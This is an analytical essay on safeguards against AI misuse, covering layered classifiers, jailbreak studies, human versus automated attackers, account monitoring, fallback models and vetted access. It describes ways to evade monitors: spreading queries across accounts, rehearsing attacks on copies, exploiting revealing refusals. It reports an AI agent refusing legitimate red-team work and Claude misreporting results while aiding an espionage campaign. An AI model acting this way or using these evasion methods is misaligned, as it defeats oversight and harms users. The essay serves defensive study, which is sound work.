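Developers keep the details of commercial safeguards secret, so outsiders can't easily tell which layer is stopping attacks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, therefore built an open stack of safeguards with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. McKenzie and colleagues used one classifier to check the inputs to a small open model, Qwen3-14B, and another to check its outputs. They tried various open models as the two classifiers.

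To make the comparison fair, *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) set the thresholds so that every version of the stack refused 15% of a set of harmless requests. No commercial service could accept that rate, which is about 300 times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's final system refused. The high limit helped the defender, because a classifier that may refuse more harmless requests can also catch more harmful ones.

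McKenzie and colleagues ran three standard attacks using two sets of questions. StrongREJECT has 313 questions on subjects from illegal goods to disinformation, and many of them have a harmless reading. ClearHarm contains only questions for which any real answer could cause severe harm. Many of the open models designed as safety classifiers did badly, and most of the stacks did worse on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT. Google's ShieldGemma was the best of the purpose-built models. Surprisingly, Gemma 2, the general-purpose model from which Google made ShieldGemma, did better with no special training and only a prompt with a few examples.

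With Gemma 2 as both classifiers, the standard attacks succeeded on 0% of the ClearHarm questions, even though the strongest attack had 40 tries at each question. A developer who tested only those attacks would have reported a perfect score. An attack designed for layered stacks succeeded on 71% of the same questions when the attacker could see which layer had blocked a request. It succeeded on 33% when McKenzie and colleagues developed it on another system and transferred it to this one.

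Hiding which layer blocked a request may account for only part of the difference between 71% and 33%, because the two attacks differed in other ways too. The first used 507 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor, and the second used 15. In the first, the researchers searched against the target itself and reported the best of several candidates. In the second, they searched against a stack built on a different model, then chose the candidates that worked best on the target's separate parts. An outsider who sees only the whole stack would need more tries to make that choice.

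The transferred attack might have succeeded more often with 507 hours, and less often without the help in choosing candidates, so the benefit of hiding the layer could be larger or smaller than 38 percentage points. Measuring it would require testing the same attacker with the same budget against the same stack twice, changing only what the refusals reveal.

The transferred attack is also worrying because an attacker can practise on his own copy of a similar stack, where no provider can see his mistakes. In this study, he would then need only about 40 requests to the real target for each question, while the direct search took many thousands. If each request had a 5% chance of being detected, as in Redwood's example, a provider would have about an 87% chance of noticing at least one of the 40. The real chance is probably lower, because a disguise that has already fooled a similar classifier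 is likely to work on most of them.

The classifier in the test stack read each answer only after the model had finished it. McKenzie and colleagues expect their transferred attack to fail against classifiers, such as Anthropic's, that read each answer while the model is writing it.

### What a refusal reveals

An attacker who can tell which layer blocked an attempt can work on the layers one at a time. In the earlier example, this cut the number of attempts needed from 1,000 to about 30. According to McKenzie and colleagues, in 2025 the interface for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request, and users of GPT-5 could infer it from indirect signs.

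McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, so that attackers can't tell which layer blocked a request. The guarded model can write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision. Refusals should also take equally long, because a quick one suggests that the first layer was responsible. The developer can equalize the timing by sending flagged requests through all the remaining stages. This adds little computation when a system refuses one exchange in 2,000, since only refused requests need the extra work.

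Uniform timing is harder to achieve when a classifier can stop an answer partway, because the user can see where the text ended unless the developer holds back the whole answer. Escalation can also reveal information, since an attacker could learn from the pause in a GPT-6 Astra answer that the first check had reacted. Anthropic's cascade seems less likely to reveal this if its second stage is fast enough to go unnoticed.

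Refusals that reveal nothing also cause problems for people refused by mistake. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the CDC, the American public health agency, working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. A scientist in that position needs to know whether to reword her question, use another model or apply for vetted access. If the refusal gives no reason, she will probably try several rewordings, which makes her record look more like an attacker's and account-level monitoring less accurate.

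A developer can avoid most of this harm by telling users why they were refused without revealing which layer blocked the request. Every refused user could get the same notice, which names the general subject and explains how to apply for access. An attacker who asked about pathogens already knows the subject, so the notice doesn't help him much. The developer has to attach the notice to the model's own refusals as well, or its absence will show which layer acted.

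Hiding the layer doesn't stop an attacker who practises elsewhere. To counter this, McKenzie and colleagues recommend keeping the classifiers and any closely related models private, and training the classifiers on private data so that they differ from models an attacker can download. But the best classifier in their study was a model that anyone can run at home, and a small company that can't afford to train its own has little choice but to use one like it.

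Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If outside scientists can't run the classifier, they can't measure how often it refuses legitimate work in their field and have to rely on the developer's average. Giving selected testers access would solve part of this problem, but it wouldn't help a user who wants to know why the model refused her request.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

A successful disguise may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that had beaten the older classifiers to the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a disguise, 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under the other.

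Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. One disguise therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other removed about half.

These losses matter most to someone who needs many correct answers and can't recognise the wrong ones. If a project needed correct answers to ten questions as hard as those in the test, the chance of getting them all would be about 5% without a disguise and less than 0.1% with the milder of the two disguises. A real attacker could do better by asking each question several times and comparing the answers. But comparison won't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, and each repetition gives the monitors another chance to notice the attacker.

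But a developer can't count on this loss as another layer. The two disguises differed by almost 17 percentage points, and some attackers have apparently found others that do less damage. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks that obtained forbidden information almost as accurate as a similar model would have given without safeguards.

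### How long experts need

The institute's testers pose as attackers and record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. By the end of 2025, they had succeeded against every system they had tested. But in two biological misuse tests six months apart, the time an expert needed rose from 10 minutes for one leading system to more than 7 hours for another.

The two times measure somewhat different things. In the 10-minute test, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the result mainly shows that the developer hadn't fixed a known flaw. In the 7-hour test, the expert had to develop a new attack. Some of the improvement therefore reflects better maintenance, which is useful because most would-be attackers will start with what they can find online. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

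The institute's seven hours cannot be compared directly with the thousands of hours in Anthropic's tests. The institute counts the time an expert needed to succeed, while Anthropic adds up the time of everyone who took part, including those who never succeeded. Anthropic's more comparable figures are the 27 hours that testers needed on average for a universal jailbreak of the oldest system in its later tests and the 100 hours for the exchange classifier. Both are longer than seven hours, perhaps because bounty testers are less practised or because the systems and the standards of success differed.

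Two tests of two systems are also weak evidence of a trend, and the institute found that progress was very uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) estimates that a jailbreak takes about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also says that some companies' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others take about five hours. A company may have good safeguards against one kind of misuse and poor ones against the rest, often because it built extra classifiers for only one subject.

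More capable models aren't automatically harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks and found an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the differences in resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to misuse if it can decode a disguised request that the smaller model monitoring it can't. The institute attributes stronger safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into building and testing them. This helps explain how the time required for an attack could rise so much in six months. It also means the time could fall again if a company releases a new model without improving the monitors around it.

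### Results from 2026

In 2026, the institute tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version was stronger.

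Six hours is close to the time it had taken to get past the better-defended system's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute had usually found other subjects much easier to attack than biology, so OpenAI seems to have put real work into its cyber safeguards. But six hours is little protection against cyberattacks, because an attacker can use the results the same day.

FAR.AI compared current models by price instead of time. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a strategy as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, then estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find one:

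| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for a strategy that worked in every field tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

The cheap results are more conclusive than the expensive ones. If a toolkit of known techniques can defeat a model for $58, a skilled attacker certainly can. The $14,000 figure means only that this toolkit would need at least that much to defeat a model, and FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker who doesn't learn from what works. For some models, adding expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some attacks and says a good result doesn't certify a model as secure.

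An adaptive attacker can also switch models instead of changing the attack. If he can get the help he wants from Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 don't protect anyone from him. They still matter for tasks that only better-protected models can do, but only temporarily, because less protected models tend to catch up.

Results for a whole stack can differ sharply from results for one layer. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the time, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any field. Different attacks may explain part of the contrast, but the 59% also appears to describe the model's trained refusals, while FAR.AI attacked the model with its classifiers in place. Similarly, OpenAI's refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra can't be converted into the hours an expert would need to find a new attack.

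## How do human attackers differ from automated ones?

The UK AI Security Institute measures the effort behind an attack in expert hours, which suits human attackers, while FAR.AI measures it in dollars, which suits automated ones. A person eventually runs out of time or patience, but a search program can continue for as long as somebody pays for it. Safeguards that wear people out may therefore barely delay a program. Monitoring may also miss a human attacker even if it easily detects automated ones.

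Real attackers often mix manual and automated methods, so it helps to separate four cases. The simplest attacker types requests into a chat window, reads each answer and decides what to try next. Another uses a search program that produces many versions of a request, scores the responses and builds on the most successful versions. A third gives an AI agent a goal and checks on it occasionally while it chooses its own steps. A fourth runs many agents at once, which divide the work and share what they find.

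| | Person typing | Person with a search program | AI agent directed by a person | Many coordinated agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and cost of attempts | Usually dozens; each takes a person's time | Hundreds or thousands; each costs little | Dozens to thousands; each costs some computing | Thousands; the cost grows with every agent |
| Speed | A few attempts a minute at most | As fast as the service allows | Seconds per step, at any hour | Many steps at once |
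| Use of feedback | Reads the whole answer and guesses why it failed | Needs a score or a yes-or-no signal after each try | Reads answers and scores them automatically | One agent's discovery can help all the others |
| New strategies | Can bring in ideas from anywhere | Mostly varies ideas that a person supplied | Sometimes finds new ones | Tries more ideas at the same time |
| Fear of bans or prosecution | High if the account is in a real name | Only the person has any, and accounts are replaceable | Only the person has any, and he is further from the act | One ban removes a small part of the operation |
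| Traces | Few requests, irregular pauses | High volume, regular timing, similar requests | Fast but varied requests; may obey text planted in a decoy | Little on each account, more across accounts |

These are tendencies, and one attacker can fit several columns. For example, the experts who got past Anthropic's cascade combined their own skill with automated tools.

### What the attacker can lose

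A ban is a serious threat to someone who has shown a passport to open his only account. Someone running a search program treats accounts more like supplies that he uses up and replaces. If a new account costs $10 and the developer bans him after every 1,000 requests, the bans add one cent to the price of each request. Bans therefore deter automated attackers much better when the developer also checks identities.

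Prosecution can deter only the person behind the software, and only if the police can identify and reach them. It does little to deter a group that works for a foreign government.

An attacker who uses an agent faces a different difficulty, because the model that drives it may refuse the work. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that an agent the security company Dreadnode uses to test other models sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests because its underlying model classified the goal as harmful. For this reason, Dreadnode chose a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI for one study. An attacker who runs his agent on one company's model to attack another's must get past both companies' safeguards, and either company may notice him.

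He can avoid the first set by running an open-weight model himself after removing its safety training. The model needn't be large. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, cites experiments in which attacking models with only a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, jailbroke much larger ones.

### People against programs, 2024 and 2025

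In 2024, people seemed to be clearly better attackers than automated methods. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red-teamers try to get models to comply with 240 harmful requests through a chat window. Up to three people tried each request, for at most 30 minutes each. The four defences they attacked all modified a small model itself, without separate classifiers. On the three defences that allowed a direct comparison, the people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Their successful attacks took about 13 to 17 minutes on average.

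In Li and colleagues' experiment, every automated attack used a single message, while about 92% of successful human attacks took more than one. The experiment therefore compared conversations with single messages as much as it compared people with machines, and the researchers advise caution about the comparison. Human red-teamers without training in biology also struggled to succeed on specialist biology questions within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit.

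A year later, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) reported contrary results in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a public platform where Dreadnode sets challenges such as making a chatbot reveal a secret. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.

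The users chose their own methods, so this isn't a fair test of automation. People who can write an attack program are probably more skilled than the average visitor, and they have little reason to write one for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes. This helps explain why successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6. Mulla and colleagues describe the manual attacks as 5.2 times faster, but their medians give a ratio of nearly eight. The gap in attempts per session is partly due to how they classified sessions, because they began by labelling those with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual.

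Persistence is the more convincing explanation for automation's success. Only about 2% of single attempts on Crucible worked, yet users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. One automated session failed 613 times before it succeeded, long after most people would have given up. In another case, a person needed only 12 attempts because they thought of a clever way to ask.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared people and a search program on the same 29 prompt injection tasks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that someone else's AI model will read. The program succeeded on 69% of the tasks, with up to 800 queries for each. People in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded on all 29.

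This comparison favours the human attackers, since the program had one run at each task and the competition pooled the results of everyone who tried. Only three participants attempted all 29 tasks. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two tasks more than the program, and the other two did worse than it. The program is therefore at least as much of a concern for a developer as one ordinary human attacker. But if the model is open to the public, many people can attack it, and only one of them has to succeed and share the result.

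### What changed in 2026

Trained agents have since beaten people at prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. The model practised against defenders that were learning at the same time, so it had to find stronger attacks as they improved. OpenAI then repeated a 2025 competition in which people had attacked GPT-5.1, using the new model as the attacker. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper.

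The figures come from the developer, and prompt injection is a different task from getting forbidden help from a model. Most attackers also couldn't build anything close to GPT-Red, because training it took about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind. Still, the gap is so large that the earlier claim that people remain the better attackers can't hold as a general rule.

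People are still better than automated attackers at some kinds of attack. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that use images or need a back-and-forth conversation, and that people still find attacks it misses. OpenAI sometimes gives it an attack that a person invented and has it find variations. This is a sensible division of labour, and an attacker could copy it.

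Software can also jailbreak models through conversation, although GPT-Red's weakness there might seem to support Li and colleagues. The survey of jailbreaks cites a 2026 experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues in which four general-purpose reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, held whole conversations with other models to jailbreak them, without human help. Their overall success rate was 97.14%. They attacked models rather than full stacks, so the result is little guide to how such an agent would fare against good classifiers. But it does mean developers can no longer assume that a patient, natural-sounding conversation comes from a person.

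The evidence on whether automated attackers can invent new attacks has also changed. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among their program's attacks. GPT-Red found a type of prompt injection that OpenAI's researchers hadn't seen before, although MIT Technology Review notes that researchers outside the company described a very similar one around the same time. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working alone, with access to a model's internals, devised attack algorithms that did better than more than 30 existing ones.

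It is less clear how much the person directing an agent still contributes. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) concludes that people can use judgment to turn background information into a strategy, while agents need someone to specify the attack methods in detail. But *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that people who worked with AI in security contests often held it back through poor prompts and gaps in their knowledge. Both can be true, because an expert gives an agent better strategies than it would produce alone, while a novice may only hinder it. The second finding is more troubling for developers, because if agents need less direction as they improve, novices can use them to make up for much of the skill they lack.

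Automated attackers also help developers, who can run them before releasing a model. One early type of attack from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against such attacks. The drop is good evidence of progress against GPT-Red, but weaker evidence of progress against other attackers.

### What a monitor sees

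Suppose a monitor flags 1% of an attacker's queries, and each query has the same independent chance of a flag. The chance that n queries produce no flag at all is 0.99ⁿ:

| Queries sent | Expected flags | Chance of no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (average manual session on Crucible) | 0.08 | about 92% |
| 50 | 0.5 | about 60% |
| 473 (average automated session on Crucible) | about 5 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | practically none |

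An automated search of 10,000 queries triggers about 100 flags, so the monitor is almost certain to detect it. With the same monitor, a person who sends 50 queries has about a 60% chance of never being flagged. The catch-once calculation still applies, but the number of queries now depends on how the attacker searches as well as on how much help he needs.

Automated attacks don't always take thousands of queries. In Nasr and colleagues' study, the program's successful attacks took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. A monitor that flags 1% of queries would miss a 13-query attack about 88% of the time and a 110-query attack about 33% of the time. Programs send thousands of queries only when the safeguards are hard to beat. Good blocking therefore makes monitoring more effective, because attackers have to make more attempts that the developer can see.

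The number of flags on an account is hard to interpret without the number of requests. If a harmless company sends 10,000 requests through the API and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the company collects about ten flags. Reviewers who open every account with three or more flags will almost certainly open this one, but will open the account of the person with 50 attack queries only about 1.4% of the time. For large accounts, a threshold based on the share of flagged requests works much better. The search program's 100 flags in 10,000 requests are ten times the harmless company's rate, and a cutoff of 40 flags per 10,000 requests would separate the two almost perfectly. Fifty requests are too few to estimate a rate, so no threshold of this kind will reliably find the human attacker.

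The calculation changes if the attacker splits his search among 200 accounts with 50 queries each. About 121 of them would have no flags, and few of the others would have more than one, so viewed separately the accounts would resemble 200 people typing. They would still have about 100 flags in total, compared with ten from harmless use, so the evidence is as strong as before if the developer can tell that the accounts belong together. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues found that an automated attack that beat the strongest deployed classifiers set off many flags while they were developing it. They conclude that developers need to monitor queries in batches as well as one at a time.

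A search program's queries are usually variations on one idea, so they are easier to group than queries from coordinated agents. Each agent can work on a different part of the task and word its queries differently.

### Programs that rehearse elsewhere

A program can also develop its attack on another model first, as FAR.AI's transferred attack did, and then send the target only about 40 requests per question. If each request has a 1% chance of being flagged, all 40 go unflagged about two times in three, so this program is even harder to notice than the person with 50 queries.

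GPT-Red did something similar in a test against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a close simulation of the agent, then used what had worked there against the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI had given GPT-Red a description of the system. An outsider would usually have a less accurate copy to practise on and would have to adjust the attack more on the real target, giving its monitors more chances to detect the attack.

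A low volume of queries is not evidence that the attacker is human, because a program may have already found the attack by testing on public models. The developer can make this harder by keeping its classifiers different from public ones. It can also search for attacks on public models itself and add those that work against its own system to its training data.

### Timing and decoys

A defender who suspects automation can look at the timing of requests. On Crucible, programs sent queries at regular intervals, while people paused irregularly to read and think. The number of requests was the strongest sign of automation in Mulla and colleagues' classifier, followed by the variety of network addresses and the regularity of the timing. A program can look more like a person if it waits between queries, but waiting slows it down. At one query a minute, a search of 10,000 queries takes about a week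 without a break.

The timing of messages reveals automation, which many honest users also use. Hundreds of evenly spaced messages are odd in a chat window, which is meant for people, but normal over an API, because most customers connect to it with software. Timing can help a developer decide which accounts to examine together, but it would be a poor reason to refuse anyone.

Decoys can distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary program. A honeypot is a server that looks worth attacking but holds nothing of value, so almost anyone who breaks into it has malicious intent. Reworr (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, added hidden instructions addressed to language models. A simple attack script can't understand these instructions and a person has no reason to obey them, but an AI agent may. An agent also tends to respond faster than a person could read and type, so using both tests is more reliable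 than using either alone.

Over about three months in 2024, Reworr's honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attacks and eight possible AI agents, or roughly one for every million attacks. That rate is weak evidence of how common agents are two years later. When agents are this rare, the tests for them have to be very accurate. If the tests had wrongly attributed only one attack in 100,000 to an agent, they would have produced about 81 false alarms, ten times the number of suspected agents.

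Later decoys try to occupy an agent after it has entered. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), which is about identifying the models behind automated attacks, describes two of them. AgentSnare adds fake files and services based on what the agent has done so far, and AgentTrap gives it a series of fake responses that build on each other. Both keep the agent away from the real target, but neither identifies the model behind it. If the victim knew the model, they could alert the company that provides it.

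Agents can learn to recognise decoys too. In *Say Shibboleth*, one attacking agent identified publicly available honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the signs to look for, but in only 19% without them. A well-known honeypot used unchanged is therefore likely to work mainly against careless attackers. *Honeyval* (2026) tests decoy servers run by language models and allows the attacking agents to report that they have found a decoy and leave. This can still help the defender, since an agent that suspects every server of being a decoy may also avoid some real ones.

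These decoys all protect networks and would be hard to adapt to a chatbot. If a developer hid test instructions in its model's answers, its customers' honest agents might obey them too. Decoys are more useful to the organisations that agents attack, while the developer has to rely on its record of requests.

### People in charge, software doing the work

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 combined human direction with automated execution. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-backed group, which used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. People chose the targets, built the system that ran the attacks and persuaded Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI then did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign.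 At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second.

If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same group could in principle run five to ten times as many operations as it could by hand. The real gain was probably smaller, because people kept the hard decisions for themselves and the agent made mistakes. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

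Researchers who test such agents find the same mixture of skill and unreliability. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) concludes that agents make simulated attacks much cheaper but often handle credentials unreliably, and it recommends expert supervision. A better system may need less supervision. In Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, a group of cooperating agents came second in a test on a large, live university network, ahead of 90% of the human participants. Gray Swan was one of the organisations behind the test, but its account fits the trend in the other 2026 results.

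The traces left by the espionage campaign were plentiful but hard to interpret. It sent several requests a second, faster than any person could type, but honest customers also produce fast, regular traffic because Claude Code is an agent. A developer could combine evidence from separate sessions, as Anthropic did, and also look for signs of human involvement. Mulla and colleagues found that users who mixed manual and automated methods left irregular manual queries between bursts of automated ones, and an attacker who returns at each decision point may leave a similar pattern. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would distinguish an attacker from an honest programmer, who also stops to check what an agent has done.

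### Limits, thresholds and reviewers

A limit on requests mainly affects programs. If each account can send 500 requests a day, a person typing will never notice, while an automated search of 10,000 queries needs 20 days or 20 accounts. But a company that has built a product on the model might reach the limit within minutes. A limit on flagged requests is fairer. Suppose the developer slows an account down after five flags. With the flag rates used above, the search program reaches that point after about 500 requests and the harmless company after about 5,000. A large honest customer would still reach it eventually, so the developer has to scale the allowance to the customer's normal traffic.

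Such limits don't stop a person who sends 50 queries or a program that developed its attack elsewhere. To catch more of these attackers, the developer has to detect more of their requests. If the monitor flags 5% of attack queries instead of 1%, the chance that all 50 escape unflagged falls from about 60% to about 8%. The improvement makes practically no difference to a 10,000-query search on one account, which the monitor would have caught anyway. A developer most worried about skilled people should therefore spend its money on monitors that read whole conversations carefully, even if they take more computing. One more worried about large searches or groups of agents gains more from linking accounts.

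The attacker's speed also determines whether a human reviewer can act in time. If a flag waits an hour for review, a person who types one request a minute sends 60 more, but an agent that makes two requests a second sends 7,200. Fast traffic therefore needs an automatic response that a person reviews afterwards. When traffic is slow, the reviewer often has time to read it before deciding, and human judgment helps more because there is little evidence.

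Reviewers should also see the flags from an automated search as one case. At five minutes per flag, the 100 flags from a 10,000-query search would take more than eight hours to read separately, and most would be variations on the same request. Reading them as a group might take half an hour, and the reviewer would immediately see that someone has been trying the same thing thousands of times, which no single flag would show.

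## What should follow when a request or an account looks suspicious?

A flag shows only that something may be wrong, and the developer still has to decide what to do about it. The possible responses run from doing almost nothing to closing the whole service:

| Response | What it prevents | What the attacker learns | How fast it acts | Cost to a harmless user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log silently | Nothing yet, but it helps later review | Nothing | At once, though the answer goes out | Some privacy |
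| Delay | Fast searches; answers that go out before a check ends | That a check reacted, if he notices the pause | Seconds | A slower answer |
| Send to a weaker model | Help beyond what the weaker model can give | That he was flagged, if there is a notice | Seconds | A poorer answer |
| Refuse | That one answer | That this version failed | Seconds | No answer |
| Ask for identification | Cheap replacement accounts | That the account is under suspicion | Minutes to days | Effort and personal documents |
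| Suspend | Further use during a review | That the account is under suspicion | Seconds if automatic | Lost work until the review |
| Ban | Further use of that account | That he needs a new account | Seconds after the decision | Lasting loss of the tool |
| Report to the authorities | Use of answers he already has | Often nothing until the police act | Days or longer | Possibly a police investigation |
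| Close the service | All misuse through it | That the developer has a serious problem | Minutes | Everyone loses access |

A response needs stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose a developer would accept 5,000 short delays to slow down one attacker, but at most one wrongful ban for every ten correct ones. In the earlier example, about one flag in 2,000 was real, so a flag is enough to justify an automatic delay. A ban needs evidence that is right about 91% of the time, so milder responses have to contain the attacker while someone gathers that evidence.

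Redwood Research suggests separate thresholds for this reason. Specialists might read only the 0.2% most suspicious requests, while the company automatically refuses or reroutes the top 2%. Redwood concedes that an attacker can use these visible responses to test variations of a request, so the company would also have to watch for such testing.

### Falling back to a weaker model

In early 2026, OpenAI began sending suspicious cyber traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, affected users could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to judge single requests instead of whole accounts in most cases, so a programmer would not lose access to the stronger model over one unusual request.

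When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, and users were notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The fallback limits an attacker to roughly the help available from using Opus 4.8 directly, but it is only as safe as the weaker model. That model can also change, and by August biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5.

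Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives some idea of how much fallback reduces performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, they prevent Fable 5.1 from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise do. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

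Broad blocking mostly burdens particular professions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for everyone else by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that new rules and retraining later cut biology fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85%, mainly for health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

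A developer could also weaken answers without saying so, which would give an attacker no sign of being detected. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5 on requests about building advanced AI models, an estimated 0.03% of traffic. After a backlash from researchers, the company apologized and decided to make the restriction visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The researchers' complaint would apply equally to safeguards against weapons. A scientist who gets a deliberately poor answer may rely on it, and she can't report a mistake she doesn't know about, so the developer never learns how often this happens. Telling users that an answer was restricted, without naming the safeguard layer responsible, seems the better compromise.

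### Vetted access

Users who often trigger the fallback for good reasons can apply for vetted access. OpenAI started such a programme for cybersecurity in February 2026. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

The programme is now called Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and its Red tier is for advanced security tests that the system's owner has authorised. In late November 2026, OpenAI listed these terms:

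| Models | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
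| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue approval does less for the newest models, presumably because trusting the wrong applicant would do more damage with those models. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Approval takes effect only when someone enables Daybreak for a request, so routine work stays under the standard safeguards.

Attackers also have a reason to steal approved accounts. In its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI tells individual users to check their identity verification and their hardware security keys, which are physical devices they need to log in. Under OpenAI's contract terms, customers must cover other people's losses if someone misuses their approved credentials, and the usual limits on liability don't apply. Customers also may not give their own users this access.

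Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has two similar tiers, Defense Access and Red Team Access, and offers individuals only Defense Access. In September 2026 the programme covered certain Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos models to follow. Some requests, including ransomware development, stay blocked for everyone, according to a letter from Anthropic to an applicant (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also runs a separate life sciences programme with the US government, which had just enrolled its first participants. Other researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus models.

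Approval can be quick. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Anthropic's system blocked in the morning and approved within three hours. It suggests that Anthropic probably looks for published work, conference talks or a security firm with customers. These are reasonable signs of good faith, but a student or a self-taught researcher may have none of them. They also don't show what someone will do with an answer, so Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data for monitoring.

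### Is human review too slow?

A person reading flags as they come in can't keep up with an automated attack. In the earlier example, an agent that makes two requests a second sends 7,200 while its flag waits an hour for review. Software can suspend the account within a second, and a person can decide afterwards whether to restore it. If the monitor flags 1% of requests and software suspends the account at the fifth flag, the agent makes about 500 requests in four minutes before it is stopped. Without the suspension, it would make about 7,700 before the review.

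So the objection applies to review as a first response, but not to review after a hold. But the hold can't take back answers to the first 500 requests, so it works best against projects that need many more.

Holds also create a backlog. Suppose the system suspends 200 accounts a day and each review takes ten minutes. Two reviewers can clear about 96 a day, so after ten days about 1,040 accounts are waiting, and the next user suspended will wait nearly eleven days. For an innocent user, that is much like being banned before anyone has reviewed the account.

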